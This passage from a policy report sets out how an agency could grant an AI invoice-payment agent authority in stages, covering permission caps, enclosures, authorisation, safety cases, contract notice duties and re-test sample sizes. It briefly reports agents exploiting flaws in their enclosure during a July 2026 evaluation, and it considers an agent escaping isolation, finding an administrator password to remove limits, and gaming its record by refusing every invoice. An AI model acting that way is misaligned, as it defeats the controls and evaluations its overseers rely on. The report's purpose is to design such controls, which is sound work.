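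A second difficulty is that several permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. A $60,000 invoice needs a clerk's approval, but three invoices for $20,000 would each pass the cap on single payments. The remedy is to limit the combined result as well as each action. The permission sheet limits payments to a supplier to $50,000 a month, so the third payment would exceed the limit in whatever order the invoices arrived. Hobbs and colleagues define safety similarly, as a set of states that the system never leaves, whatever the primary controller does.

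This works for totals because the payment system can add them up. Other combinations are harder to foresee. An agent that can read suppliers' bank details and also send email could leak those details, even though each permission seems reasonable on its own. The agency can often prevent this by removing one of the permissions, for instance by having a separate program send standard messages that contain no bank details. But nobody can be sure of finding every harmful combination, which is a good reason to keep the list of permissions short.

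The enclosure can also have flaws, and a capable agent may find them, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises October guidance from NIST and two other US agencies for organisations that train or test agents. The guidance tells them to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It recommends strict lists of permitted network addresses, a monitored gateway for all traffic, and a way to shut agents down quickly.

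Because the enclosure is ordinary software, engineers can look for and repair its flaws without understanding the model. The agency should also not depend on a single barrier. If the invoice agent escaped from its isolated environment, the payment system would still reject payments to an unlisted account. That second barrier is useful only if the agent can't disable both in the same way. If one administrator password controlled the firewall, the register and the payment system, an agent that found it could remove every limit on the sheet.

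## How can authority be granted in stages and renewed when the model changes?

Before the invoice agent can use any permission on its sheet, an official has to approve the system for government networks. M-25-22, Vought's memorandum on buying AI, requires this approval, called an authorisation to operate, before deployment, whether the agency or a contractor runs the system. The official approves one system in one configuration, but the developer may replace the model inside it several times a year. The agency therefore needs a way to extend the agent's authority as evidence builds up and to reconsider it after each change.

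### What an authorisation certifies

Civil agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework. Staff rate the system by the harm a security breach would cause, choose controls from NIST's catalogue and put them in place. An assessor tests the controls and lists the weaknesses. The authorising official then decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk, and staff monitor the controls for as long as the system runs.

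A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, puts a single Pentagon authorisation at 12 to 18 months. FedTech (2025) cites a working group's estimate of six months to three years, with costs that sometimes exceed $1.5 million per system. Both sources argue for a faster process, and neither estimate is specific to AI agents. If a developer released a new version every six weeks, eight more would appear during a 12-month review of one version.

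The official's signature mainly certifies security. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out a cybersecurity framework, and the successor the Pentagon announced in September 2025 also has "cybersecurity" in its name. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, requires evidence about the components and security of all software on the department's networks, and about the integrity of the process that built it. An invoice agent could meet all these requirements and still pay for ten chairs that never arrived.

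*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction requires each part of the department to verify before deployment that an AI-enabled capability's benchmark results are sufficient, and to keep monitoring those results in operation. But each part judges what is sufficient for its own use.

The agency still needs security controls to protect its money, because a thief with the agent's login could make payments in the agent's name. But a new model version may change the agent's behaviour without changing any of these controls, so the authorisation can remain valid.

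### Continuous and reciprocal authorisation

Under continuous authorisation, the official approves the way a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can then release new versions without a full review of each. Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* explains that automated security tests and monitoring of the live software support this approval. The September instruction also requires the government to run periodic, independent security tests.

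Under reciprocity, one organisation relies on another's authorisation. Industrial Cyber's *DoD CIO debuts cybersecurity reciprocity playbook to streamline system authorizations* describes a case in which the receiving organisation issues an "authorization to use" instead of authorising the system again, and this is valid only for the configuration the first organisation approved. If another agency had approved the invoice agent only to read records, that approval would not cover an agent that also makes payments.

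The Department of Defense's *Primary Recommendation B3*, part of a 2019 study of military software, called for reciprocity within and between the military services. The September instruction directs authorising officials to accept standard evidence from approved software platforms instead of repeating the assessment. Congress has written continuous authorisation and reciprocity into law, but War on the Rocks calls reciprocity "largely aspirational".

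Civil agencies have a similar scheme, FedRAMP, for cloud services. It reviews a service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the result. In March 2025 GSA launched a faster version, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks of "key security indicators" and lets vendors apply without an agency sponsor. GSA later gave AI services priority in the new process.

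These reforms suit AI agents in that they are designed for software that keeps changing. However, a security scan would not reject a new model that had stopped searching the branch offices. An agency could add its own behaviour tests to the same automated process. For example, it could run each new version overnight on stored invoices and hold it back if it made too many wrong payments.

### Four stages for the invoice agent

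An authorising official can normally attach conditions and an expiry date to an approval, and the Pentagon also issues interim authorisations for testing. An agency can use these powers to give an agent a little authority at first and more as evidence accumulates.

The invoice agent could start with parallel running, in which it decides on real invoices but pays nothing. It could then draft payments for a clerk to release, later make small payments alone, and eventually make larger ones. The plan below assumes that a quarter of the agency's invoices are for less than $500 and half are for $500 to $5,000. About 825 of a month's 3,300 invoices would then be small.

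| Stage | Evidence to enter | Criteria for moving up | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Security authorisation and a passed acceptance test | At most three wrong payments among 825 small invoices | The agent tries to get around a limit, or the scaffold fails to record its steps |
| Drafts that a clerk releases | Results of parallel running for the same version | At most four wrong drafts among 1,000 small invoices, before clerks correct them | Clerks release more than one in five planted errors |
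| Payments alone up to $500 | Results of the draft stage, and proof that the payment system rejects larger requests | 1,000 payments within the loss limit, and 2,995 drafts for $500 to $5,000 with none wrong | Losses reach $5,000, or any payment goes to an unlisted account |
| Payments alone up to $5,000 | The 2,995 clean drafts, from the same version | None, but an official must renew the authority every six months | Losses reach $5,000, any payment goes to an unlisted account, or an untested version appears |

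The draft stage can give a misleading result if the agency counts only the payments that go out. If the agent drafts 20 wrong payments and the clerks catch 19, the agency will count one error instead of 20. The agency should score each draft before anyone corrects it. It should also plant errors in some drafts to test whether the clerks catch them, and count wrongful refusals separately so that the agent can't gain authority by refusing every invoice.

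Someone outside the payment office should approve each increase in the agent's authority. That authority should also lapse if nobody renews it, so that the agent returns to drafting payments.

### Sizing each stage

The agency can set the failure rate for a stage by deciding how much money it is willing to lose:

> highest tolerable failure rate = tolerable loss / (number of payments × cap)

If an agency will accept an expected loss of $5,000 over 1,000 payments capped at $500 each, the agent's failure rate can be at most 5,000 / (1,000 × 500), or 1%. At that rate, the agent would make ten wrong payments on average and lose at most $500 on each. If the agency raises the cap but accepts the same expected loss, it must require a lower failure rate, and therefore more evidence.

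| Cap | Failure rate that keeps the expected loss to $5,000 | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1% | 299 |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| $25,000 | 0.02% | 14,978 |

A cap ten times higher requires about ten times as many clean runs. The agency could collect the evidence for the $5,000 cap in about eight weeks, because it receives around 80 invoices a day in that range. The permission sheet's $25,000 cap is much harder to justify with clean runs. If a fifth of the invoices are between $5,000 and $25,000, collecting almost 15,000 of them would take nearly two years.

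The agency could reasonably accept a larger loss at that stage, since automating larger invoices may save more staff time. With a tolerable loss of $50,000, the failure rate could be as high as 0.2%, and the agency would need 1,497 clean runs, or about ten weeks of invoices. It could also rely more on enforced checks, such as the rule that delivery notes must cover the full quantity. If the agency does neither, the larger invoices should stay with clerks.

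The $5,000 is an average. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of making 16 or more wrong payments in 1,000, which could cost $8,000. The agent would pay about 40 small invoices a day, so if a fault made every payment wrong, three days of payments could cost up to $60,000. The agency therefore needs a rule for stopping the agent as well as a limit on its failure rate.

The stopping rule works only if someone finds the wrong payments. Rechecking all 1,000 payments at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, which probably costs more than the $5,000 at risk. A full recheck is still worth doing once, because this is the agent's first period without a clerk. After that, the officers can recheck a random sample.

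The permission sheet's monthly limit per supplier should also be lower at this stage, for example $2,000, so that a fraudster can't send many invoices for $490. Someone who controls several registered suppliers could still get around this limit.

### Why a clean record does not carry over

The agent's record on small invoices is weak evidence of how it will handle larger ones because the work is different. A $300 invoice might have one delivery note, while a $4,000 invoice might have several from different sites.

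Suppose the agent makes a wrong payment on 5% of invoices with three or more delivery notes and never on any others. If 1% of small invoices have that many notes, the failure rate at the $500 stage is 0.05%, and the agent has a 61% chance of making 1,000 payments without an error. If 30% of the larger invoices at the next stage have that many, the failure rate there is 1.5%, and the expected loss over 1,000 payments capped at $5,000 could reach $75,000.

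More small payments would barely help show whether the agent can handle larger ones, so the plan requires evidence from drafts of $500 to $5,000 payments before the agent can make them alone. The agency can collect this evidence while the agent is paying the small invoices, so the requirement need not delay the next stage much.

The agent's new authority may also change what other people do. A supplier has more to gain from deceiving an agent that can pay $5,000, and staff may check its work less carefully after months without a visible error. The agency can't fully predict either effect from the agent's drafts, so it should start the new stage with frequent rechecks.

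### Safety cases

By the third stage, the agency has an acceptance test, a month of parallel running, two sets of drafts and a permission sheet. An official needs to know how these justify the next step. A safety case, the structured argument that British defence uses, can show this by linking one main claim to the smaller claims it depends on, and each smaller claim to evidence.

For the $500 stage, the main claim could be that the expected loss over the next 1,000 payments is at most $5,000. It depends on these claims:

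- **The cap holds.** The payment system rejected every request above $500 in a scripted test.
- **The failure rate is at most 1%.** The agent made no more than three wrong payments among 825 small invoices.
- **The work is similar.** The coming invoices have much the same suppliers, lengths and numbers of delivery notes as those in the trial.
- **The agent is the same.** The scaffold's record shows the same model version, instructions, tools and limits in every run.

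When the agency proposes raising the cap to $5,000, the official can see that the evidence for the first three claims no longer applies. When the developer replaces the model, the second and fourth claims lose their support, but the cap still holds. In each case, the agency knows which claims to test again.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several arguments that an AI developer could make about a system, including that it is incapable of causing a disaster, that outside controls would prevent one, and that it will behave well even though it could do harm. As the invoice agent's authority grows, its case moves from the second argument towards the third. The enforced limit provides much of the protection under a $500 cap, but under a $25,000 cap the agency depends much more on the agent's behaviour.

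The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage people to look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. Nancy Leveson, a software safety engineer, argued this in a 2011 paper and suggested that analysts try to show a system is unsafe. The Nimrod inquiry had found the same fault in practice.

Defenders reply that officials make these assumptions anyway, and that a written argument lets a sceptic find the weak one. After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage complacency. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that authors record specific doubts, called defeaters, and either resolve each one or openly accept the remaining risk.

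The reply is convincing only if someone has the time and authority to reject the case. For the invoice agent, the agency could give an internal auditor a month to look for invoices for which the argument fails. The auditor might ask what happens when a supplier splits one delivery across four sites. If nobody has tested that, the agency should list it in the case as an open doubt, and clerks should keep handling those invoices.

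### What the contract requires when the model changes

Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that GSA's clause expressly covers agentic systems. The clause also imposes several notice duties. The table combines accounts from Legal 500, FedScoop, and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

| Event | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a model | Give 30 calendar days' written notice beforehand |
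| Replacing or discontinuing a model | Use reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one |
| Material change that worsens performance or truthfulness, increases bias or weakens safeguards | Notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying it |
| Retirement of a model by an outside provider | Notify the government within five business days of the provider's notice, and use best efforts to provide its successor once available |

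The side-by-side period is the most useful of these for an acceptance tester, because the agency can compare both versions on the same invoices while the old one still makes payments. Zava also reports that the government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users. That wording should help an agency argue that it can test the whole agent, not only the model inside it.

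Most vendors' standard terms leave them free to change their products. According to Mondaq, GSA's clause overrides contractors' commercial agreements, so a vendor cannot use such a term to avoid giving these notices.

The duties still have gaps. A duty to make "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. The seven-day period starts when the contractor identifies the problem, so the agency may hear about a worse model only after payments have gone out. A contractor that runs few tests may never identify the problem. The agency's contract should therefore list the changes that count as material whether or not anyone has noticed harm. For the invoice agent, these could be changes to any setting that must match between the acceptance test and service.

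The contractor also can't control when another company retires a model. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. If an integrator had used its full five business days to pass this on, the agency would have had 54 days. Zava points out that OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and programming interface, which customers used to test models, to shut down on the same date. An agency that relied on those tools would have had to replace them before testing its next model.

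M-25-22 encourages but does not require agencies to insist that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the vendor return to the previous version if the new one falls short. It also suggests they consider requiring notice of new features. An agency that wants these rights has to put them in the contract, along with a duty for the vendor to keep the old version available for a fixed period.

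### Agents that fail without a new version

An agent can also stop working properly even when nobody has changed it. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) lists causes such as expired permissions, outdated search indexes and changes to the tools an agent calls. It describes an agent that an aerospace company's legal staff had built for sensitive work. When someone asked how the company would detect a failure and who would be alerted, nobody knew.

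Their remedy is a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that software checks on a schedule and after any relevant change. If an important agent fails a check, an administrator can restrict its use until someone fixes the problem. For instance, the agency could have its invoice agent find a known delivery note in the branch office database each morning. If the agent's permission had expired overnight, the failed check would reveal the problem before the agent refused dozens of valid invoices.

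Levy and Berger tested their prototype on six scenarios they wrote themselves, so they have shown only that the idea is workable. Their checker is also an AI system and could fail in the same ways as the agents it checks. A simple script would be safer for conditions like these. Neither would detect a small rise in wrong payments, because detecting one takes many more runs.

### How many runs a re-test takes

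Suppose the old version of the agent makes a wrong payment on 1% of invoices, and the agency wants to know whether the new version has doubled that to 2%. A common standard is a test that reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and detects a real doubling 80% of the time. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

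Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300. The table shows how much n depends on the size of the change.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
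| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A test with 300 invoices would therefore detect a serious failure but probably miss a doubling. If a long record in service has established the old version's rate, the agency can test the new version alone against it, which takes about 980 runs.

Running both versions on the same invoices saves a lot of staff time, because officers need to check only the invoices on which the versions disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the invoice doesn't help to show which version is better. If the two versions never fail on the same invoice, they will disagree on about 3% of the 2,300 invoices, or roughly 70. At 15 minutes each, checking these takes about 17 hours.

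The test needs only about 800 invoices if the new version fails on every invoice that the old one got wrong and on an equal number that the old one got right. The agency cannot know in advance whether this will happen, so it should plan for 2,300.

The agency receives over 3,300 new invoices in 30 calendar days, which include about 21 working days. It receives only about 1,760 in the 15-day period for a minor version, so it would have to add stored invoices. It also needs to prepare its test system before the notice arrives, because setting one up could take most of the period.

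Finding no difference does not prove that the new version is as good as the old one. The test misses a real doubling of the failure rate one time in five, and a vendor could benefit from a test too small to detect a difference. The contract can instead require evidence that the new version's failure rate is at most one percentage point higher than the old one's. If both versions fail 1% of the time, a test with 1,200 runs of each has about an 80% chance of providing that evidence at 95% confidence.

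Small increases in the failure rate can also add up over several updates. Five increases of 0.2 percentage points would take the rate from 1% to 2%. With 2,300 runs per version, a test against the previous version has only about a 10% chance of detecting the latest increase. The agency should therefore compare every new version with both the previous version and the limit it originally set.

### Approving changes in advance

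The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has faced a similar problem with AI that reads scans or monitors patients, because each significant change to a device could require a new application. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

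The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make. It then sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results the changed device must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. The guidance advises manufacturers to list a limited number of specific changes they can test.

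An agency could attach a similar plan to its authorisation of the invoice agent.

| Change | Test before release | If the new version fails |
|---|---|---|
| New invoice layout or language | 299 invoices of that kind with no wrong payment | Clerks keep handling those invoices |
| Reworded instructions or a minor model version | Old and new versions on the same 2,300 invoices | The old version stays in service |
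| New kind of model, new tool or higher cap | Outside the plan, so the agent returns to parallel running | The old version and the old limits stay in place |

A medical device manufacturer usually controls the software it wants to change and can say what it plans to do, but the integrator of an invoice agent may learn only that the developer will replace version 5.1 with version 5.2, with a general description of the improvements. Because the integrator can specify the test in advance but not the change, this kind of plan suits changes to the scaffold best and minor model updates fairly well. It suits a new kind of model poorly, since such a model could fail in ways that the old test invoices do not cover.

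Manufacturers also run most of their own tests under quality rules, and the FDA can inspect their compliance. A purchasing agency has less power over an AI vendor's internal work, so it should run the decisive test itself on invoices the vendor has not seen.

### Waiting or switching

Re-testing keeps the agency on the older model for a few weeks. If the new version would probably cut wrong decisions from 2% of invoices to 1%, and the old version handles 2,300 invoices during a three-week test, the delay means about 23 avoidable errors. The old version may also have weaknesses that fraudsters have learned to exploit.

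Switching immediately could cause 414 extra errors in those three weeks if some conflict with the scaffold makes the new version handle 20% of invoices wrongly. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected number of extra errors is about 21, almost the same as the expected saving. The two choices are therefore close on average, but 414 errors in three weeks would harm the agency far more than 23.

The agency can reduce both costs by releasing the new version in stages. The two versions would first process a few hundred invoices in parallel, which would reveal a 20% error rate almost at once. The new version could then take over drafts, and later payments below $500, while the old version kept the larger payments until the full comparison was complete. If an urgent security fix has to go live sooner, clerks can release every payment themselves until the test is finished.

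War on the Rocks also argues against rushing on the grounds that military operators avoid systems they do not trust. Deploying a model before anyone understands how it fails could therefore slow its adoption. Similarly, payment clerks who have caught several strange payments might start redoing all the agent's work.

For most changes, a re-test of a few weeks is better than a very short or very long review, provided that the system's security controls have not changed. If each authorisation takes 12 to 18 months, the agency may have to choose between an obsolete model and an unapproved one, and the developer may retire the old model before the review ends.

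The agency also needs a plan in case the new model has not passed its tests by the date the old one is retired. The safest choice is to let the new model draft payments and have clerks release them. That would take three to four full-time clerks, so an agency that no longer employs them may have to let the new model release payments before it has passed, or stop paying its suppliers.
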